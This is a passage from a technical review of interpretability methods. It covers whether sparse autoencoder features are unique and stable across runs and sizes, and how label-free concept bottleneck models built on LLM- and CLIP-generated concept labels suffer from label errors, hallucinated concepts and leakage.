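A sparsity penalty would select dictionary B, which needs only one feature for each text. But B's first feature is active for bread and inactive for chips, so anyone who named it "food" would wrongly expect it to be active for chips. Sparsity is the assumption that is supposed to make it possible to find the right concepts, but here it leads to the wrong answer. Chanin and others described this problem in 2024 and called it feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words starting with L, which may fail to be active on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word.

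Dictionaries A and C are harder to tell apart because their features are active on exactly the same texts, so the names "food" and "potatoes" fit both equally well. But adding C's potato direction to an activation also subtracts some of the food concept, while adding A's does not. Two features can therefore be equally interpretable but have different effects when used to steer the model.

Peng and colleagues give the general formula. Let a parent concept with direction a_p be active whenever its child, with direction a_c, is active. Then for any number λ,

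z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p).

Setting λ = 1 gives dictionary C and λ = −1 gives B. Peng and colleagues rule out cases like B by assuming that a child can be more strongly active than its parent. If some text had the activation (1, 3), B could reconstruct it only with a food strength of −2, but SAE strengths can't be negative. Each feature is active on the same texts in all the remaining dictionaries, but its direction varies.

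The difficulty in this example is that potatoes never appear without food. The answer can be unique if the data contain enough different combinations. Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, that these directions don't overlap too much, and that the data cover every combination of K. They prove that no other such dictionary can describe all the data with fewer than K features per input, and that a dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K features for some input. But real SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, and many combinations of concepts never occur in any text. Peng and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't prove that such directions exist in a real model.

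### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness by training two SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

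Only 42% of the features met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one had no match in any of the others.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to describe. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Someone who examined only one of these SAEs could understand its features and still miss concepts captured only by the other.

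Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model, and checked how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs had one with a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. This test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's, because only the decoder directions have to match. The table compares SAEs of different types, each with 16,384 features.

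| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs were more stable, though they leave more of the activation unexplained. Longer training makes TopK SAEs more stable only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features were still unstable.

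Unstable features seem to matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing some stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. Many unstable features responded to details of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

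Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. To see how this could happen, they created artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions lying in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Many different sets of directions can reconstruct the points in a plane. If the same thing happens in language models, some unstable features reflect real structure in the activations, but their particular directions are arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains all unstable features.

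### Larger dictionaries

If SAEs recover a model's real concepts, a larger dictionary should contain the concepts in a smaller one, plus rarer ones. Researchers have often reported instead that broad features split into narrower ones as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues predict that the broad features eventually come back.

They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 features had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs. Features that were active more often were more likely to persist. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, so the overlap isn't just a result of the texts being similar.

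Peng and colleagues also found that a broad feature disappeared and then returned as the dictionary grew. The SAEs got worse at detecting words starting with "a", then improved again at the largest sizes. When the smaller SAEs were allowed to use as many features per input as the largest ones, the dip went away. Feature splitting may therefore come largely from allowing too few active features per input.

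These results are good evidence that common features are not arbitrary, but they cover only about 2,900 features (70% of 4,096), or 2% of the 131,072 in the largest dictionary. The rest could still vary from run to run, and Paulo and Belrose found that features overlapped less between seeds as dictionaries grew. A feature can also persist across dictionary sizes without being one of the model's basic concepts. For example, SAEs of many sizes might combine two concepts into one feature if the concepts nearly always occur together.

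### Which features are active together

Two SAEs can have similar dictionaries and still describe the same input differently. In the earlier dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) is three units of the first plus four of the second, but it is also five units of the third alone. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for a unique description. If the smallest linearly dependent set of directions has more than 2m members, any description using at most m features is unique. Here that set has three members, so a description with one feature is unique, but one with two features need not be.

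In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, with 4,096 features, 40 of them active per token. After matching features between two runs, they found that the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But of the features active in either run for a given token, only 40% were active in both. This is roughly the overlap we would see if the runs shared 23 of their 40 active features.

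Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap to 63%, or about 31 features out of 40, but made the reconstruction slightly worse. SAEs often learn one feature for a direction and another for its opposite, and negative strengths let a single feature represent both. Nelson and colleagues also tried a more powerful encoder, which gave almost perfect agreement on artificial data. On Pythia, it had the lowest reconstruction error but an overlap of only 38%, so better reconstruction does not ensure better agreement.

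Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, studied a single SAE and changed the input instead. In 200 sequences, they put up to five adjectives before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", and recorded which features were active on the noun itself. Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's original features disappeared. The losses grew with each adjective and were often greater in later layers. If active features were simply a list of the concepts in a phrase, changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel" would keep the features for shovel and add one for yellow. The main test used Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, but the pattern was similar in models up to a hundred times larger.

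Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it lost features at similar rates. In the middle layers, around 60% of the missing features had been active in an earlier layer. On the noun, most of these had fallen to near zero, and few had become strongly negative.

This result means the active features can't be read as a simple list of concepts, but the SAE may not be the cause. A language model's activation for "shovel" also reflects the words before it and helps predict the words after it, so the model itself may represent a yellow shovel differently. In artificial data where concepts did combine by addition, wide enough SAEs kept the expected features. Whatever the cause, a feature named "shovel" may be inactive on a yellow shovel, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the features.

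### Constraining the dictionary and checking it against human concepts

Restricting which directions dictionaries can contain is one way to make them more consistent. In 2025, Fel and other researchers proposed archetypal SAEs, in which every direction must be a weighted average of real activations. Nelson and colleagues report that this restriction makes the directions more stable.

Stability can have a drawback, as the food example shows. Every weighted average of the bread and chips activations, (3, 0) and (3, 3), has a first number of 3, so neither potato direction, (0, 1) or (−1, 1), is possible, even after rescaling. Only dictionary B meets the constraint, so every run would find it, and its "food" feature is inactive for chips.

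Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, suggest comparing SAEs with concepts that people have chosen. A dictionary's concept cone is the set of all vectors formed by adding its directions in non-negative amounts. They train a concept bottleneck model with concept labels and check whether the direction it learns for each concept lies in the SAE's cone. Ideally, only a few SAE features should be needed to reconstruct each direction.

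In the food example, this would catch the error in dictionary B, because no non-negative mixture of (1, 0) and (1, 1) gives the potato direction (0, 1). It would not catch the error in C, because (1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (0, 1).

A cone can also contain the right directions because it contains almost every direction. For example, the cone generated by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) covers the whole plane. In a test on ImageNet using ResNet-50 activations, an untrained SAE with random weights had a coverage of 0.87, while the trained SAE had 0.17. Rocchi and colleagues therefore add other measures. One is R², the share of variation in the bottleneck's concept scores that a linear model can predict from the SAE's features. Another is an F1 score for how well the most active SAE features match the most active labelled concepts in each image. The trained SAE did better on both, with an R² of 0.71 against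 0.32 and an F1 of 0.14 against 0.04.

An F1 of 0.14 is still low. On bird photographs, the trained SAE had an R² of 0.96 but an F1 of only 0.09, because the information in the human concepts was spread over many features. Even the untrained SAE had an R² of 0.85 on birds, so we can learn little from R² alone. The archetypal SAE had an F1 of 0.10, hardly better than the ordinary TopK version.

These comparisons need concept labels, so they can test a discovery method but can't replace the labels. They also depend on the bottleneck having learned the labelled concepts properly, and Margeloiu found that it may not have.

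### Searching for the concepts behind one behaviour

Goyal and colleagues look only for the concepts that explain a particular behaviour, rather than all of a model's concepts. They add assumptions that make this set of concepts unique except for order and scale. Their method needs no concept labels, but it requires the model's outputs to be sorted into behaviour classes.

In their main example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose it usually answers yes for high-paid occupations and no for low-paid ones, but for medium-paid ones it answers yes more often for men. This gives four behaviour classes. Medium-paid men and medium-paid women differ in gender alone, and high-paid and medium-paid people can differ in occupation alone. The key assumption is that, for every concept, there is some pair of classes between which only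 that concept has to change.

The method learns a function τ that reduces an activation g(x) to a few numbers, one for each concept. These numbers must predict the behaviour class through a simple linear rule. Training also looks for an example x_k in class k and an example x_l in class l that make

‖τ(g(x_l)) − τ(g(x_k)) − δ_kl‖²

small, where the learned vector δ_kl has only one nonzero entry. In other words, there must be examples of the two classes that differ in just one of the numbers. This stops the method from mixing gender and occupation in both numbers.

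Goyal and colleagues tested this on real biographies with simulated answers, so they knew the true concepts. They measured disentanglement, which is 1 when each learned number reflects only one true concept. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, their method scored 0.86. The two SAE features that best predicted the behaviour scored at most 0.49 in any layer. Even when the researchers used the true answers to pick the best SAE feature for each concept, the score was at most 0.76.

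The comparison favours Goyal and colleagues' method, because they designed the simulated behaviour to satisfy its assumptions and the SAE was not trained to explain that behaviour. Still, it illustrates how difficult it is to find the two relevant features among an SAE's 32,000. They also applied the method to real refusals by Llama-3.1-8B and interpreted the two resulting numbers as harmfulness and topic. They could not score this result because the true concepts are unknown.

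### Retrieval without training

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) question whether learning a dictionary is necessary. Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. Given a new activation, a language model agent retrieves the most similar stored ones, reads their texts and proposes a theme, such as music. It averages the activations that fit the theme to get a concept direction, subtracts that direction's contribution from the original activation, and searches again with what is left. If music no longer dominates the results, the agent accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

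Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an SAE for Gemma 2 9B on summaries of US bills and paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each method produced a list of five concepts from a passage's average activation alone. A language model then scored each list on coverage (how many of the passage's main concepts it included) and importance (how central each listed concept was to the passage). HARP scored higher than the SAE on both measures for both kinds of text, whether the language model used the passage itself or concepts that people had written down. HARP's coverage was 1.9 times the SAE's.

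Part of this gap may come from the SAE's automatic labels, which were often vague. HARP also had an advantage on the bills. It did poorly at first because its documents included little legal text, so Balasubramanian and Feizi added some. The SAE was not adjusted in this way, although they reasonably count the ability to add text as a strength of their method, because an SAE would need retraining.

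A second test is harder to dismiss because each of its ten concepts was defined by the description of a feature in an SAE, and the SAE could use that same feature to detect which texts contained the concept. The score was the chance of ranking a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. HARP scored 0.89 and the SAE 0.70. HARP's directions were also better for steering, though both methods scored low. HARP scored 0.20 and the SAE 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines relevance to the concept, relevance to the request and fluency.

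HARP does not guarantee a unique set of concepts. When concept directions overlap, subtracting music first leaves a different remainder than subtracting celebrities first, so the order of the search can change which concepts HARP finds. A language model also names the concepts from the retrieved texts, and it could mislabel "sandy ground" as "camel hump" as easily as a person could.

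## Concepts proposed in words, and the errors in their labels

The methods described so far start from activations and look for words afterwards, but other methods start from words. A language model lists properties that might help to recognise each class, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores every image for every property. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this a standard solution when nobody is available to supply concept labels. However, a score labelled "hooked beak" may measure something other than the presence of a hooked beak.

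### Label-free concept bottleneck models

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert an existing image network into a concept bottleneck model in four steps. First, they ask the language model GPT-3 which features are most important for recognising each class, what people commonly see around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt includes two examples of a good answer. They run every prompt twice, pool the answers and apply several filters.

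| What the filter removes | Rule |
|---|---|
| Long phrases | More than 30 characters |
| Disguised class names | Text similarity above 0.85 to any class name |
| Near-duplicates | Text similarity above 0.9 to a concept already on the list |
| Concepts missing from the training images | Average of the five highest CLIP scores below a cut-off chosen for each dataset |
| Concepts the network can't reproduce | Similarity to CLIP's scores below 0.45 after the third step |

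The second filter is there because a bottleneck that recognises zebras by a "zebra" concept explains nothing.

In the second step, Oikarinen and colleagues run all the training images through both the network and CLIP. The CLIP score for image x_i and phrase t_j is P_ij = E_I(x_i) · E_T(t_j), where E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders.

The third step trains a linear layer that turns the network's activation into one score per concept. Let q be the list of the layer's scores for one concept on all the training images, and p the list of CLIP's scores for it. After rescaling both lists to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, training maximises

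sim = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

where q³ means that each entry is cubed. Suppose one photograph in five shows stripes and has a rescaled CLIP score of 2, while the other four have −0.5. Cubing turns these into 8 and −0.125. The layer then gets nearly all its credit for a high score on the striped photograph, and very little for matching CLIP on the rest.

The last step uses class labels to train a sparse linear layer that predicts the class from the concept scores. The layer has only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, so a person can read through the concepts that count for or against "lemon".

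| Dataset | Concepts | Original network | Original network, sparse final layer | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| 200 bird species | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The bottleneck is 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the original network. The whole process takes at most 20 hours on one graphics processor. Oikarinen and colleagues believe theirs was the first concept bottleneck model to work at the scale of ImageNet.

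They describe the last filter as ensuring that the concepts are truthful, but it compares the bottleneck with CLIP, not with the images. If CLIP's score for "hooked beak" actually measures whether the bird is a hawk, the bottleneck will learn to recognise hawks and pass the filter.

### LaBo and VLG-CBM

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with two others that get their labels in different ways.

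LaBo ("language in a bottle", 2023) asks GPT-3 to describe what each class looks like, then selects the descriptions that best distinguish the classes. It feeds CLIP's scores for those descriptions straight into the final layer instead of training a concept layer, so CLIP has to run on every new image. LaBo's original list for birds had at least 2,000 concepts.

VLG-CBM (2024) replaces CLIP's scores with yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes in an image. The method discards low-confidence boxes and trains a network to predict the remaining labels. It can also add crops of the boxes to the training images, so that the network learns to recognise a beak without the rest of the bird.

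### Proposing concepts without class names

All three methods use class names to obtain their lists, so they don't help someone who has a large collection of unlabelled images and no agreed categories. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) train a vision-language model to propose concepts from the images alone.

The model (Qwen3-VL-8B) writes several descriptions of each image. A separate CLIP model, which stays fixed, gives description c of image x the score

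R(c, x) = log [exp(t_c · v_x / τ) / Σ exp(t_c · v_x′ / τ)],

where t_c and v_x are the CLIP vectors of the description and the image, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the images x′ in a batch. The score is high when the description fits its own image better than it fits the others.

Suppose a batch contains three photographs of birds. "A bird on a branch" fits all three equally well, with t_c · v / τ equal to 3 for each, so its score is log(1/3) = −1.10. "Red bill, white eyebrow" has a value of 3 for its own photograph and 1 for each of the other two, so it gets a better score of log(e³ / (e³ + 2e)) = −0.24.

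Xiang and colleagues then pair high-scoring descriptions with low-scoring ones, train the model to prefer the high-scoring ones, and repeat the cycle ten times. The model produced generic descriptions when they removed the comparison with other images, and accuracy collapsed when they removed the reward for fitting the right image.

The researchers test the concepts by gathering them into a fixed list, using CLIP to score each image against the list, and training a linear classifier on the scores. This is the only step that needs class labels. The model that proposes the concepts was trained on unlabelled photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, and had no further training for the other datasets.

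| Dataset | Label-free bottleneck | LaBo | Same model before training | S²COPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 73.9% | 42.7% | 71.2% | 85.0% |
| Birds | 64.6% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 85.1% |
| Galaxies | 53.4% | 53.6% | 54.1% | 66.5% |
| Gravitational-wave spectrograms | 83.1% | 39.5% | 60.8% | 83.6% |
| Skin lesions | 71.0% | 63.7% | 65.3% | 79.3% |
| Organs, CT slices | 78.9% | 54.1% | 68.1% | 91.4% |
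| Organs, 3D scans | 65.2% | 22.4% | 58.4% | 70.2% |
| Age from faces | 53.5% | 40.0% | 50.6% | 59.0% |

The methods in the table used the same language model and the same version of CLIP, so the differences come from how each one finds and uses its concepts. But CLIP scores the descriptions both when they are selected in training and when the classifier uses them. Training therefore favours phrases with distinctive CLIP scores, whether or not those scores reflect what the phrases mean. In a separate test, ten volunteers compared lists of concepts for 39 images and preferred the trained model's list to the untrained model's 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the trained model's lists describe those images well, but not that CLIP can identify the other images each phrase applies to.

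The method can find concepts that nobody was looking for. In one collection of skin photographs, coloured calibration patches tend to appear next to benign lesions, and the model proposed "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without any prior information about the patches. Xiang and colleagues used the concepts to remove photographs with patches from the training data, then retrained the classifier. To test the effect, they inserted a patch into photographs of malignant lesions that the classifier had classified correctly. The patch made the original classifier wrong in 74.9% of cases and the retrained one wrong in 59.9%. To decide which concepts to filter on, they needed labels showing which photographs had patches.

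### What gets onto the list

A language model lists what people write about a class, and some of that may not be visible in a photograph. Debole and colleagues give examples that remained in the published lists for birds after filtering. The label-free list includes "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", LaBo's includes "named after anna mary robertson, better known as grandma moses", and VLG-CBM's includes "a trackpad or mouse". CLIP still produces a score for such phrases, and the final layer can use it.

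The list can also leave out what a classifier relies on, such as the anglers' fingers in photographs of fish. Asking what people commonly see around each class may reveal some of these things, but only if someone has written about them.

A bad list of concepts is difficult to detect from the model's accuracy. In an experiment on birds, *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) replaced GPT-3's phrases with random ones of one to five words, drawn from the whole English vocabulary. The random phrases gave the same accuracy as GPT-3's when there were 512 of them, but their accuracy dropped sharply with 64. A third list combined random colours with "wings", as in "yellow wings", and did better than random words when the list was short, even though its phrases all mean similar things.

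The reason is largely geometric. CLIP turns every phrase into a direction, and the phrase's score shows how far an image lies along it. Enough different directions together determine the image's whole vector. For example, suppose CLIP's space had only two dimensions and the best classifier for crows used the weights (1, 2). Let the list contain two irrelevant phrases, "umbrella" with direction (1, 0) and "next Tuesday" with direction (0.6, 0.8). Then

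−0.5 × (1, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2),

so a final layer with weights of −0.5 and 2.5 gives exactly the same crow score. The explanation would be that crows look like next Tuesday and unlike umbrellas.

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, do without a generated list and use the 20,000 most common words in English. They remove the class names, their synonyms and the categories above them, so that "fish" can't help to explain "tiger shark". A small network learns to map a classifier's activations into the space of a text encoder, using only the names of the classes and the classifier's own predictions. The concept scores are the similarities between the image and the words, and the weights of the final layer are the similarities between the words and the class names. The class scores are therefore

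S = (f Cᵀ)(C Uᵀ) = f (CᵀC) Uᵀ,

where f is the image's vector, the rows of C are the word vectors and the rows of U are the class-name vectors. Sammani and colleagues point out that if CᵀC is the identity matrix, this is just the classifier without any concepts, f Uᵀ. It follows that a vocabulary spread evenly in all directions would leave the predictions unchanged, whatever its words meant.

The evidence on whether general or generated vocabularies work better is mixed. Sammani and colleagues report higher accuracy with their 20,000 words than earlier bottlenecks achieved using CLIP, but Oikarinen and colleagues got better results from GPT-3 than from ConceptNet, a general database of how words are related. Xiang and colleagues compared a method that uses a general list of descriptions with the label-free bottleneck. The method with the general list was more accurate on birds (81.1% against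 64.6%) but far less accurate on gravitational-wave spectrograms (4.3% against 83.1%). A general list probably contains many words that suit birds and few that suit spectrograms. However, these methods differ in more than their vocabularies, and accuracy is a poor measure of whether the words are meaningful.

Using a short list of concepts is one safeguard. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* reports that 16 well-chosen phrases from a language model worked about as well as 312 human-designed attributes. De Santis et al. (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, count how many concepts contribute to each decision to compare models that use equally few. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a measure of how well a list suits a dataset. It also inserts a non-linear layer after the concept scores, which stops the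 final layer from recombining them as in the crow example.

### Labels that follow the context

Even when a good list contains "tail", a high CLIP score for it could mean that the image shows a tail, or just that it shows a fox. CLIP learned the word from captions, and a caption that mentions a fox's tail usually comes with a picture of the whole fox. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) call it concept hallucination when a score indicates a concept from its context but the concept is absent.

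They tested for it using three sets of images. The first shows a class with the concept visible, such as foxes with visible tails. The second shows the same class without it, such as foxes whose tails are hidden or out of frame. The third shows another class that never has the concept. If CLIP's score depends on the tail, it should be high for the first set and low for the other two. They drew the images at random and repeated each comparison ten times. The tests covered everyday objects from ImageNet, birds, and the architectural styles of monuments.

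| Dataset | Concept visible | Same class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is how often the images without the concept scored higher than those with it. Chance would give 0.50, so for birds CLIP's score didn't indicate whether the part was visible. The class affected the score far more than the part's visibility did. On ImageNet, hiding the part lowered the average score by 0.17, and changing the class lowered it by another 4.36.

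Some of these failures have another cause. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that the images without the concept include many more close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP's scores. A fairer test would compare images with the same framing. But framing seems unlikely to explain the large gap between the classes, since the concept is absent from both sets.

The same problem is likely to affect Sammani and colleagues' method, although it doesn't use CLIP. The method learns to place a photograph of a goldfish near the word "goldfish", and they give "freshwater", "fins" and "orange" as examples of words that may be nearby. A white goldfish could therefore get a high score for "orange".

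### Comparing machine labels with human ones

Debole and colleagues tested machine labels on three datasets in which every image already had concept labels. Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of simple objects, with 42 concepts for shape, size and colour, and the task is to recognise a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as glasses and moustache, and the task is to predict gender. The third dataset covers 200 bird species and has 112 concepts. Every model used the dataset's own list of concepts, so any errors came from the labels.

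They first compared the labels themselves. Precision is the share of the machine's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds.

| Labelling model | Shapes3d precision / recall | CelebA precision / recall | Birds precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
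| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

LLaVA is a vision-language model that answers questions in words. None of the three was reliable on all the datasets, and all did badly on Shapes3d, which has the simplest pictures. Debole and colleagues suggest this is because artificial images are too different from the photographs these models learned from. The study used a small version of LLaVA, and larger models might do better.

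The prompt to LLaVA also began with the image's class. For a CelebA photograph, this was male or female, followed by the question about a moustache. LLaVA could therefore answer from the class name without looking for a moustache.

### Leakage

If a moustache label partly records gender, a network trained on it will give higher moustache scores to men, including men without moustaches. This is an example of leakage, where a concept score carries information about the task that is not part of the concept's stated meaning. Debole and colleagues illustrate leakage with a "young" score that also depends on the name of a basketball team printed in the picture, which helps predict that the person is male. Leakage makes explanations misleading and can change the effect of correcting a concept score.

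To measure it, Debole and colleagues put the k concepts in order, starting with the one whose true labels are least correlated with the class. They take the first ℓ concepts and train two linear classifiers to predict the class, one from the true labels and one from the model's concept scores. They then subtract the first classifier's F1, which combines precision and recall, from the second's to get gap_ℓ. If the scores contain only what their names say, they shouldn't do better than the true labels. The measure averages the positive gaps over all values of ℓ:

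LEAK = Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (k · Z),

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 from the true labels. LEAK is 0 if the model's scores never beat the true labels, and its maximum is 1.

Here is an example with three concepts for predicting gender. "Young" is nearly useless, "hat" helps slightly and "beard" helps a lot.

```
Concepts used         True labels   Model's scores   Gap
young                     0.5            0.8         0.3
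young, hat                0.6            0.8         0.2
young, hat, beard         0.9            0.9         0

Z    = 1 − (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3  =  1/3
LEAK = (0.3 + 0.2 + 0) / (3 × 1/3)  =  0.5
```

The model's "young" score predicts gender much better than actual youth does, so it must contain information about something other than youth. The gap is zero when the models use all three concepts, so comparing only the complete models would miss the problem.

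The next table gives results for five bottlenecks, including an ordinary one trained on human labels. The results come from a follow-up study, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), which did not include the LLaVA bottleneck. Concept AUC is the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The 2025 study also calls its concept scores AUCs, but many are far below 0.5, and the follow-up reports much higher values for most of the same models. The 2025 scores are therefore best read as a rough ranking.

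| Dataset | Source of concept labels | Task F1 | Concept score, 2025 | Concept AUC, follow-up | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | – | 0.14 |
| | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| | CLIP (label-free) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
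| | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | – | 0.99 |
| | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| | CLIP (label-free) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Birds | People | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | – | 0.02 |
| | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| | CLIP (label-free) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

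Task performance is a poor guide to the quality of the concepts. On CelebA, the label-free bottleneck predicted gender better than the one trained on human labels (0.99 against 0.95), although its concepts were much less accurate. On birds, it almost matched the human-labelled model, even though its concept scores were slightly worse than guessing. VLG-CBM had far better bird concepts but identified fewer birds correctly.

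The highest leakage score (LEAK) in the table is 0.99, for the bottleneck that used LLaVA's labels on CelebA. This may be because the prompt revealed the person's gender. Human labels do not prevent leakage either, since the ordinary bottleneck scored 0.41 on the same dataset.

A low LEAK can also be misleading. In the journal version of the study, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) warn that a model with poor task predictions will have a low LEAK, because its scores can hardly beat the true labels. This applies to LaBo on birds and VLG-CBM on Shapes3d. The bird labels are also hard to beat, because the majority vote gave every photograph of a species the same labels, which Debole and colleagues say are sufficient to identify the species. The values of 0.01 and 0.02 are therefore weak evidence that the bird concepts are clean.

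### Why good accuracy hides these errors

The final layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores, without using the concepts' names. A score therefore only has to differ between classes to be useful, whether or not it matches its name. A "tail" score that actually detects foxes is more useful for recognising foxes than one that drops whenever the tail is out of view. The test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so context that helped in training also helps in testing.

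For the bird task, the label-free bottleneck started from a network already trained to recognise the 200 species, so its activations contained nearly everything needed. The concept layer only had to pass on enough of this information, whatever the concepts were called. When Debole and colleagues gave the models the dataset's 112 concepts instead of longer generated lists, the models did worse on the bird task than the original papers had reported. They suggest that a longer list lets through more information about the class, as we'd expect from the experiment with random words.

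Developers who use task accuracy to choose between concept lists or labelling models may therefore get worse concepts. To check whether the concepts are right, they need at least some images with trustworthy concept labels.

### How well the remedies work

VLG-CBM tries to reduce these errors by making the labelling model locate each concept in the image. This worked well for birds, where its concept AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.45 for the label-free bottleneck. On CelebA and Shapes3d, however, VLG-CBM had the lowest concept AUC of the three methods. Part of the reason may be that "young" and "attractive", unlike a beak, have no definite location in a photograph, so a box around a face is not evidence that the person is young.

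Kazmierczak and colleagues try to repair CLIP's scores instead. CLIP's score is approximately a sum of contributions from its attention heads, the units that gather information from different patches of the image. Their method, CHILI, filters out patches with abnormally large values, then compares each head's contributions with masks that show where the concept is. It gives heads whose contributions overlap well with the masks a weight near 1 and the others a weight near 0, and uses the weighted sum as the new score.

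Suppose one head responds to the tail of a fox and contributes 4, while another responds to its fur and contributes 12. The ordinary score is 16, and hiding the tail reduces it by a quarter, to 12. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the two heads, the new score is 3 + 3 = 6, and hiding the tail halves it to 3. The new score is more sensitive to the tail but still partly reflects the fur.

CHILI improved the scores only slightly. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured how well the scores separate images that contain a concept from images of the same class that don't. The AUC rose from 0.550 to 0.587 for monuments, from 0.495 to 0.596 for ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 for birds. Using the new scores in a bottleneck lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset. They acknowledge that a single head may respond to both an object and its surroundings, in which case no weight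 can separate the two. CHILI also needs masks of the concepts for its training images, a kind of concept label that takes more work to produce than a yes or no.

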